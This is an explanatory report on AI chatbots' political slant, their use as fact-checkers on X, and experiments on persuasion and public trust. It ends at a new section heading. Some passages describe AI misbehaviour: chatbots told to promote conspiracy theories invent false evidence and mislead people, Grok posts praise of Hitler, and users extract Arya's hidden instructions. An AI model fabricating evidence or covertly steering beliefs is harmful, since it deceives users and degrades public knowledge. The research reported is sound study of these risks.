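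In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X after Grok generated insults about President Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. China sets rules in advance, and has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. The US Office of Management and Budget's memo lets federal agencies ask vendors what they changed to satisfy foreign governments.

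### How slanted are the answers?

Researchers can study a chatbot's political slant by coding the text of its answers (measured slant) or by asking readers which way the answers lean (perceived slant). Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied perceived slant in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments. Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

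*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers thought nearly every model's answer leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Readers saw the largest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second largest in those of Musk's company xAI. In a later round of ratings, described in Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, readers rated Grok the furthest left of the major models, and Gemini was the only one they did not see as clearly left-leaning.

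One question put to chatbots was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. Gemini's answer gave strong arguments for both sides, and readers saw it as neutral.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, readers saw less slant in them, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality, even above answers that favoured their own side. If people choose assistants the way they rate answers, their makers have the same commercial reason to be neutral that AP had when it sold to papers of both parties.

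Readers' ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because the questions mostly concerned values and, as Hall points out, people may see a plain statement of fact as biased. A neutral manner can also make an answer worse. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and Gemini answered that it was up to each person to decide.

### Short answers and forced choices

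The best-known measurement from 2026 is a *Washington Post* test of six models. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked each model the questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study, limited answers to 30 words, and coded by hand whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The table compares the *Post*'s figures, taken from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, with those from two earlier tests. The versions of each assistant differ between columns.

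| Assistant | Political quizzes, late 2025 | Readers' ratings, late summer 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Left | Left | 80% |
| Claude | Newer version mostly refused | Left | 43% |
| Grok | Further right than before on one quiz, left on another | Furthest left | 40% |
| Gemini | Refused | Close to neutral | 7% |
| Arya | Far right | Not tested | 50% |

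Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative, shows how much results depend on the test's format. It scored as far right when Brookings made it choose among fixed answers, but when the *Post* asked it for short essays, half of them gave only left-leaning arguments.

The *Post*'s 30-word limit left little room for a second point of view. Anthropic told the newspaper that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the result. An informal rerun suggests that the one-sided answers were mostly due to the test's format. With the *Post*'s instructions, GPT-5.5 again gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. That fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% with no instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 38%, 17% and 9%.

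But when the rerun kept only questions that really divide the parties and set no instructions, AI judges still placed about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre. Most of those answers gave arguments from both sides but came down closer to the left, and the *Post*'s coding would have counted them as balanced. So the *Post*'s method probably overstates how often assistants leave out conservative arguments and can miss a preference in answers that include them.

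Some of the questions were also poor tests of balance. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini gave an argument in favour, so its answer was balanced by the *Post*'s measure, but few conservatives would say the other models had left out their view.

In Denmark, researchers who tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 recommended that people not use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

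### What the makers do about it

OpenAI published its own test in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, in versions that ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had an AI model grade ChatGPT's answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- offering political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to discuss a political subject without good reason

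OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because it is a share of all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic followed a month later with a test built on pairs of requests, such as for one essay defending a Democratic policy and another defending a Republican policy. A model scores well if its responses to both are equally thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. Anthropic also checks how often Claude acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses, and says it tests for bias before every launch.

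Grok scored near the top of Anthropic's test a few months after readers had rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. The two results are compatible because an assistant can help both sides equally well with essays and still lean one way when asked what the country should do.

Hall objects mainly that OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models as judges. A model may not detect a bias it shares, and Hall found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The public also has little reason to trust a company that grades itself. Brookings adds that outsiders cannot tell how the companies developed their tests or whether anyone has audited them. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, because Anthropic released its test for others to use.

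The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the Media Research Center, also disputed OpenAI's results. It asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. The group called this prompt neutral. The prompt doesn't favour either party, but it rules out a balanced answer.

xAI has intervened more directly. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for this "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version gave low fertility rates as the answer. That same week Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI removed an instruction that had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

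Even after these changes, Grok gave one-sided answers from the left more often than from the right across all the questions in the *Post*'s test. On transgender rights, however, it gave only right-leaning arguments, which matches Musk's public position. An owner can evidently change an assistant's answer on a chosen subject overnight, but shifting its overall political leaning seems to be much harder.

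### Does accusing an assistant of bias weaken it?

Fox News has carried the Media Research Center's charge that chatbots rely on left-wing media, and Trump and Musk have called AI "woke" many times. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what such credibility attacks do to an assistant's power to correct a false belief. They ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026:

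1. Participants chose between opposing statements on six economic topics and rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. One statement in each pair was a misconception by the standards of most academic economists, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. About 93% of those who answered held at least one misconception, and the results cover only these people.
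2. The researchers divided them at random into four groups. One group saw a blank waiting screen, and another read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read the same message along with facts about Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.
3. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT about one of their misconceptions. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.
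4. Participants answered the original question again. Anyone who switched to the economists' statement got a score of 0.

Everything in the fourth group's message was true. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump. Anyone can therefore portray ChatGPT as hostile to either party using only facts about Altman.

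Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points among people who saw no message, 0.93 points among those who saw the message about training data, and 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger message. The stronger message thus cut ChatGPT's effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of participants who completely reversed their opinion fell more steeply, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

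People who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against them, and had seen its maker beside a politician they probably disliked, still shifted their views about 72% as much as people who had read nothing. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference, so the standard disclaimer that an AI system may be biased probably does the maker little harm.

Among people who saw no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The attacks raised that belief to similar levels in both parties, and their effect on persuasion did not differ significantly between the parties. Strong and weak partisans also reacted similarly.

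People who got the stronger message wrote more and argued back more, though DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might stop making an effort or dismiss what ChatGPT told them. For a common reference, this is better than indifference, because someone who argues with a source is still dealing with its evidence.

The 28% figure may be too low. Everyone in the results had started out agreeing with a misconception, and some people who give an extreme answer once will give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Every group had a conversation, so the size of this drift is unknown. If it accounted for 0.2 points in every group, ChatGPT's true effect would be 1.00 without an attack and 0.66 with the stronger attack, a reduction of 34%.

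Outside an experiment, people who think an assistant is against them can choose not to ask it. The stronger message made participants less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, but the survey could not measure the effect of that reluctance because it paid them to finish the conversation. On the other hand, real attacks seldom come seconds before a conversation. The study also covers only one brief exchange with one model, GPT-4.1, on economic topics.

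### Fact-checks from the other side's chatbot

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found less resistance. Its left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots both ran on GPT-5.1. Each had instructions to reflect its side's principles and searched only that side's news outlets, plus fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The 705 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a 5-point scale, asked a chatbot about each, and rated them again. In the first study, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot.

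The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot correct | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot correct | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct checks worked even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the participant's. The chatbot's politics made a clear difference only when it confirmed a true headline that favored the participant's opponents. Those confirmations raised trust less among participants who saw the chatbot as politically distant. People may reasonably be warier of a partisan source when it confirms news that helps its own party.

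Wrong verdicts also swayed people, and calling a true headline false did about as much harm as a correct verdict did good. The left-leaning chatbot judged 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, depending on the study and the type of headline. Both had access to professional fact-checks, and an assistant without them might make more mistakes.

DiGiuseppe and Robison changed only what people believed about the assistant. He and colleagues changed the assistant's sources and framing, and let participants infer its politics from a list of outlets and colour-coded citations. Nobody warned these participants that the assistant was working against them. They also had less reason to resist, since they were judging individual headlines, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were defending opinions about economic policy.

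The comparison groups also differ. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared an assistant under attack with the same assistant without the attack, but He and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so their study can't show how much persuasive power a chatbot loses by being partisan. Together, the results suggest that an explicit accusation does more harm than a visible lean. An experiment that included both neutral and slanted assistants, each with and without an accusation, would test this properly.

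When He and colleagues let people choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Republicans on X similarly tend to pick Grok over Perplexity. The study offered no unslanted option, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that people prefer unslanted answers.

### Assistants built for one side

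Gab and Trump's network Truth Social both offer assistants meant for conservatives. Gab trained and instructed its assistant, Arya, to hold conservative views. In 2024 users got Arya to reveal its instructions, which included believing that the 2020 election was rigged and that climate change is a scam. Truth Social built its assistant, Truth Search, on Perplexity's search assistant and seems to have changed little except the sources it cites.

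Arya's training succeeded in making its quiz answers right-wing. Brookings found that it fell into the most right-wing category of a Pew quiz, "faith and flag conservative". It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while most other chatbots gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them. But the training seems to have made Arya less reliable. When Brookings asked each question three times, Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of them, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "ly agreeStrong" for "strongly agree".

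Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, and the citations often had little to do with the question, but it still scored left of centre on both quizzes. In a few hours of use, DiResta got citations almost entirely from Fox News, the *Epoch Times*, the *Washington Times* and Just the News. Yet when she asked whether the 2020 election had been stolen, its answer was no.

DiResta attributes this to the sources, since the Fox articles the assistant cited acknowledged that the election was not stolen. A search assistant that depends on partisan outlets can therefore still get a disputed fact right if those outlets have published it. Fox has a particular reason to be careful about this fact, because in 2023 it paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over false claims about the 2020 election.

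## Chatbots as fact-checkers and the case that they bring beliefs together, 2025 to 2026

People on X can tag Grok in a reply to any post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers publicly in the thread. Perplexity has a bot on X that works the same way. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X added the bot.

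*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers every English-language fact-check request that X users sent the two bots between February and September 2025. The 1,671,841 requests, about 7,000 a day, made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. Most concerned politics, economics or current events, and some were probably jokes.

### Fact-checks on X

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Earlier studies found the same difference using professional fact-checkers or panels of ordinary people. A bot that checks posts accurately will therefore probably contradict Republicans more often, and some of them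 will take this for bias.

The two bots gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, at least one bot gave a verdict between true and false. The contradictions matter more because people's choice of bot partly follows party, so a Republican and a Democrat who check the same post will sometimes each get an answer that supports their own side.

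Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. When the researchers used Grok through the programming interface, its agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from their agreement with each other. The Grok bot on X therefore seems to be worse than the model behind it. Klem and Peters similarly found more flattery in most consumer chatbots than in the bare models.

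Fact-checking is hardest when an event is only hours old. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-generated footage of fake strikes and old footage from other wars spread on social media. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes the trouble Grok had with this footage. Indicator advises people not to trust Grok's verdict on any single piece of breaking news or conflict imagery, though it accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts.

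In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a bot's fact-check made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok, which did not happen when the bot named was Perplexity. This may be because Perplexity is less well known, which also seems to help Reuters, or because it has no owner as politically prominent as Musk.

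Grok may also be displacing a system that was better at showing agreement. In X's Community Notes programme, users write corrections to posts, and X displays a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. A published note therefore shows readers that some people on the other side accept it, which a reply from Grok does not. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes but could not show that Grok had caused it.

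### The argument for convergence

In early 2026 several writers argued that chatbots would nevertheless make people's factual beliefs more alike. Their argument has four premises:

1. People get much the same answers whichever chatbot they use.
2. Those answers are closer to expert opinion than what people would otherwise read.
3. The companies that make chatbots have commercial reasons to keep them accurate.
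4. People's beliefs move toward the answers they get.

Matthews distinguishes media that make people's pictures of the world diverge from media that bring them closer together. The printing press made them diverge in the sixteenth century by letting Protestants reach far more people than earlier heretics had, and by letting readers compare texts and notice where they conflicted. Social media also makes them diverge, by showing each user different material. Matthews expects chatbots to work more like network television, because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user adds instructions or context. Instagram shifts its users' views on average even though they don't believe everything they see there, and he thinks chatbots can do the same.

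The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that a handful of companies control the technology. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, and the cost of chips keeps most competitors out. The leading companies hire from the same few thousand researchers and train their models on overlapping text, in which newspapers and academic publishers are heavily over-represented. The article argues that chatbots' mistakes therefore tend to favor mainstream opinion over fringe theories.

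The data from X support this only in part. Grok and Perplexity seldom contradicted each other outright, but they agreed on just over half of posts. The posts were probably harder than the average question, since someone took the trouble to ask both bots about them, but a common reference would also be most useful for claims like these.

The philosopher Dan Williams is mainly interested in whose opinions chatbots spread. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* to 3 March 2026. In passages that the columnist Chris Roper quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams argues that social media gave more influence to popular views that elites had kept out, including conspiracy theories and quack medicine. He thinks chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion". According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he also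 points out that a chatbot can go through the evidence with one person at a time and address their particular doubts, which no mass medium could do. He compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which experts would assemble facts for the public.

Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of chatbots. He warns that experts are sometimes wrong and that it could be dangerous for everyone to draw on the same opinion. Roper objects that chatbots don't always reflect expert opinion, because they also learn from the prejudices of social media.

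### Do companies have a reason to be accurate?

Eric Levitz argues in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) that AI companies have a stronger commercial reason to be accurate than social media companies do. A social media company earns money from attention, so it loses nothing if a false claim attracts more attention than a true one. An AI company earns money largely by selling useful work to businesses, and a law firm will not pay for entertaining but false summaries of cases. Levitz thinks it is hard to make a model accurate for lawyers and flattering for everyone else without damaging it, and gives Musk's attempts to change Grok as an example.

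An opinion piece in the Miami Herald disputes the premise. It argues that if a chatbot is free and its maker sells advertising, the maker profits from keeping people talking, and that validating their political grievances does this better than correcting them. Levitz concedes that a company falling behind in the competition for business customers might take this approach.

The commercial argument is probably strongest for facts that customers check. A lawyer who relies on an invented case will soon find out, but few customers would notice or cancel a contract if a chatbot were wrong about immigrants and crime. xAI also changed, overnight, Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Commercial pressure may therefore keep a model broadly accurate without protecting any particular answer.

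Levitz's other argument is that pride is less of an obstacle when a chatbot makes the correction. People often refuse to admit a mistake to avoid losing face, especially if others are watching or the person correcting them is rude. A chatbot is patient and polite, the conversation is usually private, and nobody competes with it for status. This is plausible, but a private change of mind adds nothing to common knowledge, and it is harder to back down on X, where other people can see the exchange.

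### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

The journalist John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tried to measure the effect for the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He used tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the article in UnHerd (2026), describes the method like this:

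1. Burn-Murdoch set up simulated users, each of them a language model. He gave half of them beliefs taken from the survey data.
2. The simulated users discussed political subjects with the leading chatbots.
3. He estimated where each user would end up by averaging the user's first opinion, with a weight of 80%, and the chatbot's reply, with a weight of 20%.

All the chatbots nudged people away from the extremes, Grok toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

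The averaging step makes some convergence nearly certain. If a user's first position is u and the chatbot's is c, the user's final position is 0.8u + 0.2c. Suppose two users start at −10 and +10 on a political scale and a chatbot gives both an answer at −2. They end up at −8.4 and +7.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 16. The gap would also shrink by a fifth if the chatbot gave both users any other answer on the scale, even one at the far end.

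Flattery weakens this effect but does not remove it. If the chatbot shifts its answer by b points for every point by which users differ, the gap between users is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2b. A chatbot whose answers differ by half as much as the users' opinions (b = 0.5) still narrows the gap by 10%. Under this formula, the gap stays the same only if the chatbot's answers are as far apart as the users' own opinions. So the simulation is reasonable evidence about what chatbots tell people with different politics, but almost none about how far real people would move.

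Rosen-Birch makes a similar complaint about the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in *Science* in which chatbots were used to persuade people. According to LSE, training a chatbot for persuasion made it up to 51% more convincing in that study, and suitable instructions made it 27% more convincing. An ordinary assistant would presumably have less effect. Rosen-Birch is less fair in accusing Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch reports that chatbots with information about the user's politics still moderated hardliners on both sides, though this may not hold over months of conversation with the same person.

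Experiments with real people also point toward moderation. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine and immigration policy among representative samples of Americans. In the first of two experiments, polarisation fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked to chatbots that opposed one of their most extreme political views, and those views became more moderate. But these chatbots were meant to change people's minds, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a fact usually ends the conversation after getting it.

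### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then received all three, with instructions to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

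Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, and the drop persisted two months later. In the first of two studies, 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Even among people who thought the 2020 election had been stolen, belief in that theory fell by about 11 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected their data, which reduced the number of people in the main analysis from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the average effect at about 20%.

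Many of those theories were decades old, and GPT-4 Turbo had been trained on plenty of text debunking them. But disputes like the one over the Minneapolis shooting begin while the facts are still coming out. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). The participants suspected a conspiracy.

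In both experiments, talking to the chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. It also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot argued less from evidence and more often urged people to wait for it. This did not increase their trust in the official explanation. In the Kirk experiment, where more was known, trust rose by about 5 points.

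Republicans initially believed these conspiracy theories more strongly than Democrats, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the conversations helped. This is encouraging for the idea of a common reference, since both events were intensely partisan. The evidence is mixed on whether people became more sceptical of later theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the chatbot about it had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt. After the Kirk experiment, being assigned to the chatbot had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a Michigan church.

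### Talking people into them

Chatbots can be as persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories as when arguing against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

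| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The researchers had allowed the chatbots to invent evidence in every row except the third, and most did. Fact-checking software rated as false 40.7% of Claude's claims in favour of conspiracy theories, 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

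Requiring GPT-4o to use accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. Some of the promotion still worked, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who checks such an answer claim by claim may find nothing wrong.

Participants could not easily tell which kind of chatbot they had. In the first study, they rated the one promoting the theory more informative and more collaborative than the one debunking it, and saw the two as about equally unbiased. People on both sides might therefore accept a misleading assistant as readily as an honest one. But a second conversation, in which the chatbot admitted the deception and rebutted its own false claims, lowered belief to about 6 points below where it had started.

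Debunking did have a larger effect than promoting the theory on what people were willing to post. In the last study, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would publicly support the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while Claude and Grok raised it by less than 9 points when they argued for the theory. Debunking made people more cautious about posting even when it did not change what they believed, possibly because they feared for their reputations. If so, chatbots could improve public argument somewhat more than private belief.

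For the convergence argument, these results mean that people may well move toward what a chatbot tells them, but persuasion does not in itself move them toward the truth. Whether they move toward the truth depends on what the chatbot says, which depends on its training and on the instructions its maker or another company gives it.

### Agreeing on something false

A government can influence a chatbot's answers without owning the chatbot. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, published six studies in *Nature* in May. They first compared answers across languages and found that chatbots were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This could have other causes, so they looked more closely at China:

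- Text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for the media appears in the data that companies use to train language models.
- When the researchers gave an open model additional training on such text, it answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders.
- Commercial chatbots also gave more positive answers about these subjects in Chinese than in English.

The second of these tests is the strongest evidence that the text can cause slant, but it covered only one model and did not measure how much of any commercial chatbot's slant the text explains. People who ask the same assistant about the Chinese government may therefore get different answers depending on the language they use. If people who ask in Chinese agree with each other, they could be agreeing on the state's version.

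Chatbots' values seem to vary less between languages than their judgements of governments do. In an experiment reported in The Argument, Kelsey Piper asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek 15 questions in several languages. The chatbots tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them. Some of those speakers would presumably object to this as foreign influence, just as a liberal would object to state propaganda.

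Waight and colleagues conclude that governments now have more reason to control the media, because doing so may also shape what chatbots say. DiResta sees a similar incentive behind the fight over Wikipedia's sources, but a government that already runs its country's newspapers doesn't have to persuade Wikipedia's editors.

Honest mistakes can also spread this way, because if most people consult a few similar chatbots, fewer of them will see a conflicting source that prompts them to check. Levitz adds that chatbots take readers and income from news organisations, which then produce fewer of the reports that chatbots depend on. A March 2025 Pew study cited by The Argument found that people were half as likely to click on a link when Google showed an AI summary above its search results. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

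### How much could chatbots change public opinion?

Political scientists have often found that it is hard to change many people's minds for long. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will not change this, because most people will still follow little political news. It predicts larger effects from cheaper propaganda and from governments that build their preferred story into AI systems.

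A rough calculation supports some of this caution. In a summer 2026 poll, 22% of American adults said they got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a week. If every one of them discussed a false belief with a chatbot and their belief in it fell by about 7 points, as in the Kirk experiment, average belief across all adults would fall by only about 1.5 points. The actual drop would be smaller, because most of them would never raise the subject and most chatbots would not be trying to persuade them.

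But many people use chatbots for years and ask about hundreds of subjects, so small effects may add up. A few extra minutes of Fox News a week were enough to move votes. The people who gain most from fact-checks may also be the ones who need them least, since someone has to doubt a claim before asking about it. Levitz worries that chatbots will inform people who look for the truth while AI-generated propaganda reaches everyone else.

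### What people say about chatbots

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 American adults between 29 July and 10 August, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Only 9% said verification by an AI bot or agent would make them very or extremely likely to consider information factual, the lowest share for any of the 12 options. The share was 17% for verification by the media, 49% for verification by scientists and 60% for being based on data.

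People also trusted AI chatbots less than any other source in the poll for information about the government. The table compares trust with daily use for some of these sources.

| Source of information about the government | Use it at least daily | Trust it a great deal or quite a bit |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 42% | 12% |
| National TV networks | 35% | 22% |
| Cable news networks | 28% | 18% |
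| Public TV or radio | 19% | 27% |
| National newspapers | 19% | 20% |
| AI chatbots | 11% | 7% |

People seem less hostile to chatbots when asked about accuracy instead of trust. In the same poll, 16% thought chatbots' results were always or often based on facts, about the same as the 18% who thought so of media reporting. The share with little or no confidence that AI information is reliable also fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although only 9% were very or extremely confident.

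AP-NORC did not publish trust in chatbots by party, but 29% of adults overall have at least moderate trust in them for information about the government. If the average across Democrats and Republicans is also 29%, the chance that a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican both trust chatbots is at most about 8%, calculated as before.

Partisan trust in a source can change quickly when control of it passes from one side to the other, as happened with federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust in information from the agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. (AP-NORC's summary describes these people as having a great deal or quite a bit of trust, but its chart shows that the figures include moderate trust.) The chance that a Democrat and a Republican both trusted the agencies hardly changed,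 from about 19% to 20%. Strong trust fell from 30% to 12% among Democrats but rose only from 8% to 9% among Republicans, so the change of government seems to have lost the agencies many firm supporters without gaining them new ones. Trust in an AI assistant might change in the same way if its ownership became a partisan issue.

### What people do

Americans use chatbots more than their stated opinions would suggest. The share who get information about the government from a chatbot every day rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. To check news about the midterm elections, only 4% go first to a chatbot, but 37% start with an internet search, which often puts an AI summary above the links. Many of these searchers read an AI answer without thinking that they asked an AI anything.

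People can use a source without trusting it, as the figures for social media show. But the experiments suggest that people who say they distrust AI still change their minds when they talk to it. In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but belief still fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points among those with minimal trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT kept most of its effect on people who had just read that it was biased against them.

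Participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation, so the results can't show how many people would seek one out. The requests on X are also limited as evidence because they come only from people willing to ask, and some of those people probably want help winning an argument more than an answer.

What people say about chatbots also matters because it affects what they expect of each other. In the AP-NORC poll, 66% said they would be not too likely or not at all likely to consider information factual if AI had verified it. Someone who cites a chatbot in an argument can reasonably expect the other person to dismiss it, even if a private conversation with the same chatbot would have changed that person's mind.

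## Personalised search, feeds and assistants, 2009 to 2026

The argument that chatbots make people's beliefs more alike depends on people getting much the same answer to the same question. Personalisation could give them different answers, a complaint critics made about search engines long before ChatGPT. In December 2009 Google began tailoring search results for everyone, including people who had not signed in. Eli Pariser, who had run the left-wing campaign group MoveOn, argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that people would end up with different facts without knowing it. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information about the company and the other got news of the spill, although both were left-leaning women from the north-eastern United States.

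Pariser thought Google's personalised filter was worse than partisan television because users had not chosen it, could not see it and shared it with no one else. People who watch Fox News have chosen the channel, know its politics and see the same programmes as millions of others.

### Tests of the filter bubble

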